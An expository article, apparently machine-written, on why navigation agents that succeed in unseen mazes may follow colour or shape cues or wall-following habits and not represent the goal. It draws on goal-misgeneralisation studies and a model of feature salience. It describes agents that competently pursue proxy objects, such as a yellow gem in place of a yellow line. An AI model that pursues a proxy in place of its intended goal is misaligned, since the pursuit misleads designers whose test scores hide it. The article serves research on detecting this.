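# Salience and path-following heuristics that look like goal pursuit in navigation tests

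## Why reaching the goal in a new maze does not show that an agent represents it

A navigation test measures how well an artificial agent finds its way to a goal in an unfamiliar environment. The agent is a program that receives observations, such as a picture of a maze or the image from a robot's camera, and returns movements. Its policy is the rule, learned or written by hand, that maps observations to movements. Researchers train the agent in many layouts (arrangements of walls, corridors and objects) and then score it in layouts it did not see in training. Software usually generates the layouts, so new ones take almost no effort to make. For example, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) uses a new 8-by-8 maze in every training episode, puts one goal object of a fixed colour and shape in it, and gives the agent 200 steps to reach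 the object.

Training mostly takes one of two forms. In reinforcement learning, the agent collects numerical rewards (say, +1 for touching the goal and a small penalty for every other step), and an algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total. In imitation learning, an expert supplies example routes, and the algorithm adjusts the policy until its moves match the expert's. The expert can be a program. In *SPOC*, Ehsani, Gupta and colleagues (2023) trained a household robot on the routes of shortest-path planners in about 200,000 computer-generated houses. The planners used the true map of each house, while the robot had only its cameras and a written instruction.

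Two scores are standard. The success rate is the share of test episodes that end with the agent close enough to the goal, which in current work typically means within 3 metres, according to *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026). Path efficiency enters through "success weighted by path length", or SPL, a measure that Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, recommended as the field's main yardstick:

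$$\mathrm{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k \in W} \min\left(1, \frac{d_k}{a_k}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the total number of test episodes and $W$ is the set of successful ones, so a failed episode adds nothing to the sum. For each successful episode $k$, $d_k$ is the length of the shortest route to the goal and $a_k$ is the length of the route the agent took. An agent that always arrives but takes routes twice as long as necessary scores 0.5, as does an agent that takes the shortest route in half the episodes and fails the rest.

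### From a high score to a represented goal

An agent that threads its way through an unfamiliar maze and stops at the right object looks as if it knows what it is after. Spelled out, the reasoning runs:

1. The agent reaches the goal in layouts it has not seen.
2. It cannot have memorised the routes through them.
3. Only a policy that represents the goal would succeed in them.

Therefore the agent represents its goal.

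The first premise can be measured, and some trained agents clearly satisfy it. *Beyond Specialization* (Jestel, Bach and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated robots on 1000 maps from each of four map generators. A policy trained on all four kinds of map reached the goal in 91.5% of runs on average.

The second premise can fail, but experimenters know how to make it hold. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) varied the number of training levels in 16 generated video games from 100 to 100,000. Agents trained on few levels overfitted, doing well on those levels and much worse on others. Closing that gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. If an agent trains on thousands of mazes, or on a new one every episode, and then does as well on mazes it hasn't seen, it has learned something more general than a list of routes.

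The third premise is false if even one policy can succeed in unseen layouts without representing the goal. Such policies are easy to describe because a maze generator varies some features and keeps others fixed. *Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2018) tests on 1000 new mazes with new doors, starting points and goal positions, but the goal is always a yellow block, as it was in the 1000 training mazes. A policy that heads for yellow can therefore rely on the same cue in the test mazes as in training.

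The point holds for any test that draws its layouts from the same source as training. Let $D$ be the distribution of layouts that the generator produces, and let $J(\pi)$ be the average reward that policy $\pi$ earns over $D$. If two policies make the same moves in every layout that $D$ can produce, they have the same $J$. Training on reward therefore does not favor either one, and testing on any number of fresh draws from $D$ cannot distinguish them. Imitation learning has the same limitation, since two policies that both match the expert's moves fit the examples equally well. This is true even though the expert had a destination on its map, because the learner copies only the moves.

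In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) distinguish between tests on new instances from the training distribution and tests on a shifted distribution. They argue that benchmarks relying only on procedural generation limit how precise research can be, and they recommend combining generation with factors the experimenter controls directly. This control matters more than the number of mazes when testing whether an agent represents the goal, because a thousand more layouts with a yellow goal would increase confidence in the first two premises but not the third.

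*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) argues that a stand-in for the goal will often be easier to learn than the goal itself, because it uses simpler features or brings reward more often along the way. This counts against defending the third premise on the grounds that a trained network would be unlikely to learn a heuristic that happens to match the goal in every training layout. The paper studies goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues something other than the goal its designer intended. In one of the paper's mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. The agent could still navigate mazes well, and its training score had given no sign of which feature it was following.

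How easily an agent can rely on a stand-in for the goal depends on how it is told what the goal is. Anderson and colleagues distinguish goals given as a location, a kind of object or a kind of area. The robots of Jestel and colleagues receive the direction and distance of the goal at every step, and the goal moves from map to map, so a policy that ignored this signal would reach the goal only by luck. When the goal is always the same object, the policy needs no such signal and can reach the object by following whatever feature it learned to rely on in training.

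### What representing a goal would involve

A goal representation is an internal state that specifies which outcome an agent seeks. Changing that state while leaving everything else the same, including what the agent perceives, must be enough to make the agent pursue a different outcome.

Psychologists have long used a similar behavioural criterion. *Hierarchical Action Control* describes an action as goal-directed when it is demonstrably sensitive both to changes in its consequences and to changes in the value of those consequences. To test for either, experimenters change the consequences or their value and observe whether behaviour changes. Repeated success under constant conditions does not provide this evidence.

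Two kinds of policy can reach the goal without representing it. The first, cue approach, is moving toward an object that has a certain visible feature or stands out from its surroundings. It closely resembles what researchers of animal navigation call beaconing, in which an animal tracks its position relative to a single cue and, according to *From Objects to Landmarks*, needs no other information about the environment. *Navigational Strategies and Their Neural Correlates* ranks beaconing among the most basic strategies because it requires little computation and appears early in human development. The second, a route habit, is a way of moving through corridors that does not depend on what the goal is, such as keeping one hand on the wall or preferring to go straight. An agent with a route habit can reach a goal it never registers if the corridors lead there.

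Cue approach is the harder of the two to tell from the real thing, because a policy that approaches yellow must detect yellow. It may do a good deal more. In a maze with walls it has to find a way round them, so somewhere inside it there may be an accurate record of where the yellow object is and of how the corridors connect. All of this is information about the maze. It leaves open whether anything in the agent specifies that the yellow object, as opposed to some other object it detects equally well, is the thing to reach. The preference for yellow may simply sit in the fixed connections between picture and movement, with no separate state that one could set to "blue" instead. (Whether such a fixed preference already deserves the name of a goal is a further question.)

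The same distinction applies to studies of agents' internals. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found eleven channels in a network whose activity tracks the position of a piece of cheese in the maze. Yet the network sometimes ignores the cheese and goes to the corner where the cheese was in training, so it registers the cheese without reliably seeking it. Raising a single activation in one of these channels often sent the agent toward the corresponding spot, which is why Mini and colleagues speak of goal representations. But an agent with the fixed goal of reaching cheese would also change course if it were made to perceive cheese elsewhere, so the edit does not show whether they changed the network's goal or its perception of where the cheese is. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in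 Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a language model navigating a grid written out as text. They could decode the goal's approximate position from the activations at one layer, but they could change the model's moves only by editing all layers at once, not single layers. Decoding the goal's position is therefore weaker evidence of a goal representation than redirecting the agent.

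The standard test also could not reveal a goal representation even in an agent that had one. If the goal is the same in every episode, the state that specifies it does not vary between episodes, so no difference in behaviour can be traced to it. An agent with a goal representation and an agent with a fixed preference for yellow will produce identical records.

### Three policies in one maze

In a very small example maze, the agent sees the whole layout from above and starts at the foot of a corridor that runs three squares north to a T-junction. Both arms are four squares long. The right arm ends at a yellow block, the only object in the maze, and the left arm ends at a bare wall. The instruction is "go to the block", and the episode ends when the agent touches the block.

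The approach-yellow policy takes the shortest path to whatever is yellow. The corridor policy follows the wall on its right. The instruction policy works out which object the instruction names and takes the shortest path to it. All three go three squares north and four squares east, so each succeeds in the minimum seven steps and earns an SPL of 1. Only the instruction policy contains a state, the identity of the named object, that we could change by itself to send the agent elsewhere.

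Anderson and colleagues would object to ending the episode on contact with the goal. They write that an agent "must not merely stumble upon the goal" and require it to signal that it has finished. This rule is sensible, and a corridor policy that never gives the signal would fail it. But an approach-yellow policy could still pass by signalling when it stands next to something yellow, and a corridor policy could pass by signalling whenever an object blocks its way.

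Changing the maze or the instruction can distinguish the policies. Moving the block to the left arm distinguishes the approach-yellow policy from the corridor policy, and painting the block blue distinguishes the approach-yellow policy from the instruction policy. Suppose also that a red ball has been at the end of the left arm all along, and that its presence alone doesn't change any of the three routes. Changing the instruction to "go to the ball" then distinguishes the corridor policy from the instruction policy without any change to the scene. The table shows which way each policy turns at the junction.

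| Change | Approach-yellow policy | Corridor policy | Instruction policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | right | right | right |
| Block moved to the left arm | left | right | left |
| Block painted blue | no yellow to approach | right | right |
| Instruction changed to "go to the ball" | right | right | left |

Each change makes one policy behave differently while the other two still take the same path. An experimenter who only moves the goal can rule out the corridor policy but cannot detect the approach-yellow policy.

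The usual scores can also hide a difference that is obvious from the first turn. With the block in the left arm, the corridor policy enters the right arm, finds a dead end, follows the wall back and reaches the block after 15 steps. Under a limit of 200 steps, that counts as a success. Only the SPL reflects the detour, dropping to 7/15, or about 0.47, and a reader who saw that number averaged over many mazes might attribute it to clumsy planning. The order of arrival matters for the same reason in mazes with two objects, so Brown and Young record which object the agent reaches first.

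This design has a precedent in animal experiments. The Barnes maze is a round platform with holes along its rim, one of which leads to an escape compartment. *Place vs. Response Learning* describes a "dual-solution" version in which the escape hole stays in one place and has a visual marker beside it, so an animal can find it equally well by learning the place or the marker. The experimenters then block all the holes, move the marker to a different one and see where the animal spends its time.

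Unlike the three policies in the table, a trained agent can combine several habits. Take an agent that approaches yellow when it sees yellow and otherwise follows the right-hand wall. When the block turns blue, the agent still goes right and touches the block, so it looks like an agent that followed the instruction. Moving the block to the left arm as well as repainting it would expose this agent, because it would still turn right at the junction. Testers can also measure how much success requires no goal at all by using a goal-blind baseline, which is the score of an agent given no information about the goal. Langosco and colleagues computed one for a platform game in which the agent should collect a coin, by counting how often a policy that treats the coin as invisible runs into it anyway.

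## Heading for the distinctive object: how the heuristic works and when it is enough

Cue approach is easiest to examine as a rule with two steps. For every object $o$ in view, the agent adds up the weights of the object's features:

$$V(o)=\sum_f c_f\,\phi_f(o)$$

Here $\phi_f(o)$ is 1 if the object has feature $f$ (such as being red or being a cross) and 0 otherwise, and the weight $c_f$ is how much that feature counts. The agent takes the shortest path to the object with the highest total. The approach-yellow policy at the T-junction is the special case in which yellow has a positive weight and every other feature has a weight of zero.

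An agent that represents its goal may find its path exactly as an agent using cue approach does, but it uses its specification of the goal to choose the object. In cue approach, the weights determine which object the agent chooses, so their source matters a good deal.

### Two senses of salience

An object can have a high score because of the scene or because of the agent's training. Stimulus salience is how much an object stands out from its surroundings, so the same red ring has high stimulus salience among blue rings and almost none among red ones. Learned salience is how readily training makes a feature control behaviour, and it is a property of the feature rather than the scene. Suppose an agent trained on blue goals now faces one red ring and three blue ones. It goes to the red ring if its weights follow stimulus salience, and to a blue one if they reflect what it learned.

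The most tightly controlled evidence on learned salience comes from image classifiers, which don't navigate. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the right answer) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). In one experiment, each image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each gave a clue to the correct label. When the two clues were equally reliable, the network relied more on the circle the larger the circle was. When the circle's availability was set to four times the square's, the network stayed biased toward the circle even when the circle was the less reliable clue. Bias here means relying on the circle more than a statistically optimal classifier would, so the circle's usefulness does not explain it.

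In practice, a feature's availability is hard to measure separately from how well it predicts the label. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rises with its correlation with the true label. A feature that training appears to favour may therefore owe part of its advantage to how well it predicted the label.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, manipulated learned salience directly in a navigation task. Their simulated mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese in a maze that also contains a dish, and in most training mazes the cheese and the dish are in the same place. The agent receives the maze as a stack of grids, or channels, each marking where one kind of thing is. The experimenters kept one channel for the cheese and varied how prominently the input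 encoded the dish by changing the number of redundant channels that marked it. With a single dish channel, agents given ordinary training tended to go for the cheese even when mazes that separated the two objects were rare. Adding dish channels, without changing the rewards or the mazes, made agents significantly more likely to pursue the dish.

The evidence doesn't support a fixed ranking in which colour always beats shape or the reverse. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) trained classifiers on images in which colour and shape predicted the label equally well, and colour was much easier to read off from the trained network. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) traces such preferences to the number of pixels a feature occupies, how far its colour deviates and how much it overlaps with other features. Swapping the pixel counts of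 the strongest and weakest features reversed the network's preference, and equalising signal strength removed any preference among colour, shape and texture. Learned salience depends jointly on the network, the way the images are drawn and the task.

Stimulus salience and learned salience are also easy to confuse because one property can raise both. A large patch of an unusual colour stands out in the scene and gives the network plenty of pixels to learn from. To separate the two, an experimenter has to change either the surroundings or the agent's training while keeping the other fixed.

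### When approaching a cue is enough

In a given layout, an agent using cue approach makes the same moves as one pursuing the goal if the goal is in view, the goal is more distinctive than every other object in view, and the agent can find a path to any target it picks.

With only one object in the maze, the scoring condition is easily met. Colour, shape or contrast with the floor is enough, provided the object's score is high enough for the agent to move toward it. With several objects, the goal must have the high-scoring feature and the others must not. If the goal is a red cross and the maze also contains a red ring, an agent that scores only colour will score them equally and reach the cross first about half the time. If the experimenter paints the cross blue, the same agent will go to the ring every time.

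The heuristic can survive training even if the goal lacks the feature in some mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a theorem that gives a condition for this. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training mazes in which pursuing the stand-in reduces reward, and let $\varepsilon$ be how far below the best possible average reward the training process may stop. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy that always pursues the stand-in loses at most $\alpha$ on average, so training may stop at such a policy when $\alpha \le \varepsilon$. The theorem shows only that this can happen, since it does not model which policies a network tends to learn.

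Their experiments show roughly how large $\alpha$ is in practice. With six channels for the dish, ordinary training produced agents that went for the cheese once about 1% of training mazes separated the two objects. In a second environment, where the stand-in was the top-left corner of the maze rather than an object, the share needed was about 10%. Longer training helped a little. When 0.1% of mazes separated cheese from dish, the agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish after 200 million steps, but at lower shares the extra steps brought diminishing returns. So a designer can include some counterexamples in training and still get an agent that follows the cue.

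The rule can only score objects the agent can see. In a maze seen from above, the goal is always visible, but a robot with a forward-facing camera may start with the goal behind a corner and see only other objects, or none at all. If the red cross is around the corner and a blue ring is the highest-scoring object in view, an agent that always approaches the top scorer will go to the ring, even if the cross would score far higher. An agent with a minimum score for approach would ignore the ring, but it would need some other way of moving until the cross came into view. An agent that represents the cross as its goal would also have to search, but it would have a reason to pass the ring.

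Path-finding is the least obvious of the conditions. Suppose the goal is three squares to the north, behind a wall. An agent that moves only when doing so reduces its straight-line distance to the chosen object will walk up to the wall and stop, even though it chose the right object. The skill can also depend on where the goal was during training. The network that Mini and colleagues saw heading for the corner instead of the cheese had trained only on mazes with the cheese in the 5-by-5 region at the top right.

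How an agent fails also depends on whether its path-finding is general. An agent that can reach any object will go promptly to the wrong one, and an observer can tell which feature attracted it. An agent that can only find its way to the trained target will wander when the target changes, and an observer will learn little from its record about what it was seeking.

### Twelve goals and 276 choices

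Brown and Young's basic experiment meets all of these conditions during training. The single goal is always in view because the agent sees the whole maze as a 128-by-128-pixel image, and the changing walls force it to learn general path-finding. A policy that chose its target by redness alone could therefore earn a perfect training score when the goal is red. Brown and Young wanted to know which features the agents would come to rely on, and whether one could predict this from the agents' training.

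The maze generator makes each square a wall with probability 0.2 and discards any maze with open squares that the agent could not reach. The agent receives a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for every other step. The 12 goal objects combine three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). The agents are convolutional neural networks, a standard design for processing images, with 4.8 million parameters. They train with proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, for 3 million steps per stage.

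Twelve agents had one stage of training, each on a different goal. Brown and Young then trained copies of each agent for a second stage, one copy per red or black goal, which produced another 96. They left out blue second goals because red and blue each occupy one colour channel of the image, so the results should mirror each other. The analysis of preferences uses these 108 agents. For the modelling described below, they added agents that had trained with distractors in the maze, for a total of 298.

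Testing used pairs of objects. Adding a fourth colour, green, and two more shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond, made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent ran 100 episodes with each pair, and Brown and Young recorded how often it reached one object first, the other first, or neither. "Preference" below refers only to these frequencies.

An agent that had only learned to reach a lone red cross might have behaved erratically when faced with a green circle and a black ring. To test whether the agent's choices had any order, Brown and Young gave every object a score using the Elo system, which is used to rank chess players. The system makes a demanding assumption, that the odds of choosing A over B depend only on the difference between their scores. If an agent chooses A over B 75% of the time and B over C 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 for each pair, so it must choose A over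 C at 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. Brown and Young fitted the scores on three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. The object with the higher score was the more popular one in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties where popularity differed by less than 10 percentage points.

To find out which features influenced these choices, Brown and Young averaged the scores of all objects that shared a feature. Shape generally had more influence than colour. The cross was the strongest feature and black the weakest, and agents trained on black goals generalised by shape instead. The maze walls are also black, so a black goal stands out less than a red one. Low stimulus salience during training may have led to low learned salience afterwards, but they did not change the colour of the walls to check.

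Shape has the advantage on average, but there are clear exceptions. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. How much an agent values red after training on a red goal therefore depends on the goal's shape.

Agents trained in two stages showed the effects of both. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still had strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds, though neither feature brought any reward in the second stage. Across all the two-stage agents, features that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than they did in comparable agents that never trained on them.

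Earlier learning could also keep a new preference from forming. After training on a red diamond and then on a red cross, an agent valued crosses much less than an agent trained on the red cross alone. The first agent's score for red had risen instead. The order of training had a clear effect when the two goals shared a feature, and the cross was often valued much less if it came in the second goal than in the first. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals had no feature in common.

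The learning curves are consistent with this explanation. Performance often fell when the goal changed and then recovered quickly. For some agents it did not fall at all, because the new goal had a feature they were already approaching.

These results come from a narrow set of experiments. All the agents used the same architecture, learning algorithm and kind of maze, and none had more than two stages of training. Each training sequence was run with only one random seed (one set of random starting values). Brown and Young suggest that the many related training sequences partly make up for this, which is reasonable for the averages but less so for the individual agents they use as case studies. By comparison, *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained 100 agents with different seeds on a single task.

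The ranking of shape above colour is the finding least likely to hold in other settings. Brown and Young attribute it to a known bias of convolutional networks, citing *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018). But that paper also points out that a network can identify a colour from a single pixel, which makes colour much simpler to learn than shape. In an earlier maze, Langosco and colleagues found that colour took priority over shape.

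### A model of how features gain value

Brown and Young go on to predict an agent's preferences from its training sequence alone. Their method, which they call latent policy gradients, replaces the network's millions of parameters with ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, and simulates how training would change them. The value of an object is

$$V(\phi) = \phi \cdot S w$$

The vector $\phi$ lists the object's features as ones and zeros, as in the scoring rule above. The vector $w$ holds ten numbers, called latents, which start out equal and change during training. The saliency matrix $S$ stays fixed during training and determines how strongly each latent affects the value of each feature. The weights $c$ in the two-step rule are the entries of $Sw$. If $S$ is diagonal, each feature has its own latent and its own salience. If $S$ has nonzero entries off the diagonal, training on one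 feature can change the value of another. Brown and Young also observed this effect in the agents and call it feature confusion.

Values turn into choices through a standard formula. With objects $a$ and $b$ in the maze, the probability of reaching $a$ first is

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{V(a)}}{e^{V(a)} + e^{V(b)} + 1}$$

The 1 in the denominator stands for reaching neither object, which has a fixed value of zero. With a single goal $g$ in the maze, the formula reduces to $P(g) = e^{v}/(1+e^{v})$, where $v = V(g)$.

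Simulated training then adjusts $w$ to increase $P(g) + \tau h(P(g))$. The function $h$ is the entropy of the choice, which is largest when the agent is equally likely to reach the goal or not, and $\tau$ sets how much entropy counts. Without this term the value of the goal would grow forever. The slope of the objective with respect to the latents is

$$\nabla_w J = (1-\tau v)\,P(g)\,\bigl(1-P(g)\bigr)\,S^{\top}\phi_g$$

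Everything in front of $S^{\top}\phi_g$ is a single number, so each update moves $w$ along the same line, toward the latents that affect the goal's own features. Movement stops when $1 - \tau v = 0$, which means that the goal's value has reached the target $1/\tau$. Starting from latents $w_0$, the end point is

$$w = w_0 + \frac{1/\tau - \phi_g \cdot S w_0}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi_g\rVert^2}\,S^{\top}\phi_g$$

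Geometrically, the settings of the latents that give the goal exactly the target value form a hyperplane, the equivalent of a flat plane in a space of ten dimensions. Training projects $w$ onto this hyperplane, moving it to the nearest point. A second stage of training projects the result onto the hyperplane of the second goal. The formula holds for mazes without distractors. A distractor adds a term to the slope that lowers the value of the distractor's features.

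Brown and Young fitted 57 parameters to the choices of all 298 agents: the 55 free entries of $S$, the entropy weight $\tau$ and a common starting value for the latents. The diagonal of $SS^{\top}$ gives each feature's effective learning rate. Among the features of the training goals, this rate ranges from 8.9 for the cross to 1.6 for black. It is 4.5 for red and 3.5 for the diamond, which is consistent with the preference for red in the agent that trained on a red diamond.

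The model predicted the favoured object in 87.71% of pairs, or 79.03% when Brown and Young counted only the episodes in which the agent reached something. When fitted on one-stage agents alone, it also predicted the two-stage agents much better than a version based only on the most recent goal. But a version without the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, so the order effects are real but explain little of the overall variation.

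### The red cross, worked through

A small case with round numbers shows where the preferences come from. Let $S$ be diagonal with a salience of 1 for colour and 2 for shape, let the target value be 3, and let the latents start at zero. The goal is a red cross, so $\phi_g = (1,1)$ and $S^{\top}\phi_g = (1,2)$, whose squared length is $1^2 + 2^2 = 5$. The formula gives

$$w = \frac{3}{5}\,(1,2) = (0.6,\ 1.2)$$

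Each feature's value is its latent multiplied by its salience. Red has a value of $1 \times 0.6 = 0.6$ and the cross shape has a value of $2 \times 1.2 = 2.4$, which add up to the target of 3. Shape is twice as salient as colour but has four times the value, because salience affects both how far training moves the latent and how strongly the latent influences the score.

Now suppose this agent enters a maze with a red ring and a blue cross, both new to it. Blue and the ring shape are worth nothing to it, so the ring scores 0.6 and the cross 2.4. Of the episodes in which it reaches either object, it reaches the cross first in $1/(1+e^{-1.8})$, or about 86%. (Across all episodes, it reaches the cross first in roughly 80%, the ring first in 13% and neither in 7%.) Red and the cross shape predicted the reward equally well throughout training, so the clear and stable preference for crosses that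 an observer would see comes entirely from the difference in salience between the two features.

The same arithmetic reproduces what happened in two-stage training. If the diamond shape also has a salience of 2, and training uses a red diamond first and then a red cross, red already has a value of 0.6 when the second stage begins. Red and the cross shape then split the remaining 2.4 of the target in a 1-to-4 ratio.

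| Value of feature | Trained on red cross only | Trained on red diamond, then red cross |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.60 | 1.08 |
| Cross | 2.40 | 1.92 |
| Diamond | 0 | 2.40 |

Because of the first stage, the cross ends up with less value than it would otherwise have, and red with more. The cross's lower value is the inhibition that Brown and Young found. The diamond keeps its full value because the second stage does not affect it. The inhibition resembles blocking in animal conditioning, where a new cue gains little value if another cue already predicts the reward. Brown and Young note that their model resembles the Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning, which predicts blocking.

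The values in the table also imply that, after the second stage, a red cross is worth 3.00 to this agent and a red diamond is worth 1.08 + 2.40 = 3.48. The simulated agent has learned its new goal as fully as the model allows, but if it meets both objects it will choose the old goal about 62% of the time. This preference could not affect its score in the second stage, because those mazes contained no diamonds.

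An agent's consistent ranking of 24 objects, including many it never trained on, is therefore weaker evidence of a represented goal than it seems. Any rule that adds up feature weights and chooses by the totals will produce a consistent ranking, and the weights can come solely from how quickly training attaches value to each feature. Brown and Young's comparisons suggest that such a rule accounts for most of the order in their agents' preferences. Giving every agent a separate score for each of the 24 objects reduces the prediction error from 0.368, the error of guessing at random, to 0.092. Scores built only by adding up feature values reduce it to 0.125, about 88% of the same improvement.

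Some of the remaining 12% could come from agents that respond to particular combinations, such as a red cross, rather than to redness and crossness separately. The fit also does not show that the networks lack a goal representation, because the latents summarise behaviour and Brown and Young did not look for anything inside the networks that corresponds to them.

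## Following paths without a goal: wall following, forward bias and exploration habits

Unlike cue approach, a route habit can lead an agent to the goal without an object to aim for, if the maze's corridors eventually lead everywhere and the agent has enough time to walk them. For wall following, a short calculation gives the time needed.

### Why a wall follower always arrives in a maze without loops

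Some test designers deliberately use mazes that are trees, meaning that there is exactly one route between any two open squares and no corridor loops back on itself. All 1,050 mazes in *Lost in Aggregation* (2026), a navigation test for language models, are trees, so every choice at a junction is plainly right or wrong.

A tree with $n$ squares has $n-1$ openings between neighbouring squares, because if you build the maze one square at a time, each new square needs one opening to join it to the rest, and a second would close a loop. An agent that keeps its right hand on the wall enters each side branch, turns round at the dead end and comes out again. A full tour back to its starting square takes it through every opening exactly twice, once in each direction, for a total of $2(n-1)$ moves. The tour passes through every square, so the agent reaches the goal within $2(n-1)$ moves wherever the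 goal is.

An 8-by-8 maze with thin walls between its squares has 64 open squares, so a wall follower's full tour takes $2 \times 63 = 126$ moves. Under a limit of 200 steps, which Brown and Young use, a wall follower succeeds in every such maze with at least 74 steps to spare. A competent agent that represents its goal also succeeds every time, so the two have the same success rate. The step limit matters only in larger mazes. The largest in *Lost in Aggregation* are 30 cells wide, and a full tour of one takes 1,798 moves between cells.

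Most searches end well before the tour does. At the T-junction described earlier, the corridor policy needed 7 steps to reach the block in the right arm and 15 to reach it in the left. These add up to 22, which is $2(n-1)$ for a maze of 12 squares. The same formula gives the combined moves of two agents, one following the right-hand wall and the other the left-hand wall, in any tree where the start and the goal are both dead ends. Both agents walk the direct route, and exactly one of them explores each side branch, going in and coming out, because each branch lies to one side of that route. The average is therefore $n-1$ moves per agent, or 63 in a maze of 64 squares.

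A random walker is far slower than a wall follower. In a tree, its expected time from the start to the goal and back is $2(n-1)d$ moves, where $n$ is the number of squares and $d$ is the distance from start to goal. With 64 squares and a distance of 14, that is 1,764 moves, or an average of 882 each way. The wall follower is about 14 times as fast, even though it has no more information about the goal. An agent can therefore beat a random baseline by a wide margin without having a goal.

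### What path length adds, and where the habit fails

Path efficiency, measured here by SPL, distinguishes a wall follower from an agent that heads for the goal, even when their success rates are the same. Suppose again that the start and the goal are dead ends 14 moves apart in a maze of 64 squares. If following the right-hand wall and following the left-hand wall each take about 63 moves, the SPL is about 0.22. If the right-hand wall happens to lead directly to the goal, following the left-hand wall takes 112 moves, and the average SPL is about 0.56. An agent that sees the whole maze and heads for the goal scores 1.

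This comparison is fair only if the agent could have known the shortest route. An agent that sees only the corridor in front of it has to search whether or not it represents the goal, so its SPL may be no better than a wall follower's. High efficiency across many goal positions is strong evidence against a route habit, but not against cue approach.

*Lost on Campus* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can wander much more with little change in its success rate. The test puts a model that processes images and text into 3D reconstructions of a real university campus. The model receives a photograph of its destination and three camera views, and it must stop close to where the photograph was taken. Qwen3.5-27B normally writes out its reasoning before each action. When the experimenters removed that step, its success rate at a distance of 5 metres fell only from 34.1% to 31.2%,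 while its average path length more than tripled, from 14.5 to 48.8 metres. Success weighted by path length (SPL) fell from 31.9% to 21.5%.

Whether the model has to stop at the goal matters just as much. Another model in the same test, InternVL3.5-8B, came within 5 metres of the goal at some point in 48.6% of episodes but stopped there in only 13.7%, after walking 44 metres on average. It ranks last of the eight models in the main comparison, but would rank third if passing near the goal counted as success.

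Wall following can also miss the goal entirely. A loop in a maze encloses an island, a block of wall that touches no other wall. An agent following the outer wall never switches to the island's wall, so it may never reach a goal beside the island. Open space has the same effect. In an empty 5-by-5 room, an agent that starts at the edge circles the 16 squares along the walls and never enters the 9 in the middle.

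Brown and Young's mazes have many loops. With a wall probability of 0.2 per square, a 2-by-2 block is completely open with probability $0.8^4$, or about 41%. An 8-by-8 grid contains 49 such blocks, so on average about 20 are open before the generator discards mazes with unreachable squares. Because of these loops, the limit of 126 moves provides no guarantee in these mazes.

An experimenter can use this weakness as a test by placing the goal beside an island. If the corridors are wide enough, or divided in the right places, the island's wall leads somewhere the outer wall does not, and a strict wall follower that starts at the outer wall will always miss the goal. But learned habits are rarely strict. An agent that usually follows the wall and occasionally turns at random will eventually reach the goal, so success doesn't rule out a looser habit.

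### Exploring without using what exploration finds

Agents can also learn a general way of exploring. In *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation*, Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues (2018) asked whether an agent exploring a new maze uses what it finds there. Their agent had a first-person view of a 3D maze and a network with memory. It received a reward of +10 for touching the goal, then reappeared in the same maze with the goal in the same place. An episode lasted 1,200 steps, so the best plan was to find the goal and then return to it as often as possible. The experimenters also penalized the agent 0.2 for touching walls, to discourage it from moving along them early in training.

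They generated 1,100 mazes, trained agents on up to 1,000 of them and tested on the remaining 100. One of their measures, which they took from earlier work, compares the first search with the later ones:

$$\text{Latency-1:>1} = \frac{(N-1)\,\tau_1}{\tau_N-\tau_1}$$

Here $N$ is the number of times the agent reaches the goal in an episode, and $\tau_i$ is the step at which it arrives for the $i$-th time. If an agent reaches the goal at steps 300, 450, 550 and 700, its returns take about 133 steps on average and the ratio is 2.25. A wall follower that reappears at the same starting point each time repeats the same route, so its ratio is 1.

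The other measure, Distance-inefficiency, is the distance the agent travels on its return trips divided by the approximate shortest distance for those trips. The ideal value is 1. The measure leaves out the first search because the agent cannot take the shortest path to a goal it hasn't found.

Dhiman and colleagues trained and tested an agent on one maze, moving the goal between episodes. The agent generally returned to the goal faster than it first found it, although its routes were longer than necessary. In unseen mazes, they found no measurable sign that the agent used what it had discovered. Average reward rose when the number of training mazes went from 10 to 100, then stayed level up to 1,000. They suggest that 100 mazes gave the agent enough variety to learn an average exploration strategy, and that more mazes did not improve it.

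Tests in two very simple mazes showed the agents' strategy. In a square circuit with two ways round to the goal, agents trained on 1,000 mazes took the shorter way 50.4% of the time, no better than chance. They set off in the direction they were already facing. In another maze, designed so that the initial direction would not decide the choice, they took the shorter way 42.6% of the time, though the results varied too much for this number to mean much by itself.

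These results are old and come from a single kind of network. They show that the agents either did not remember where the goal was or did not use that memory. Something in the agents may still have specified what to look for, because an agent with no memory of the maze could recognise the goal on sight and turn toward it.

### Agents without vision or instructions

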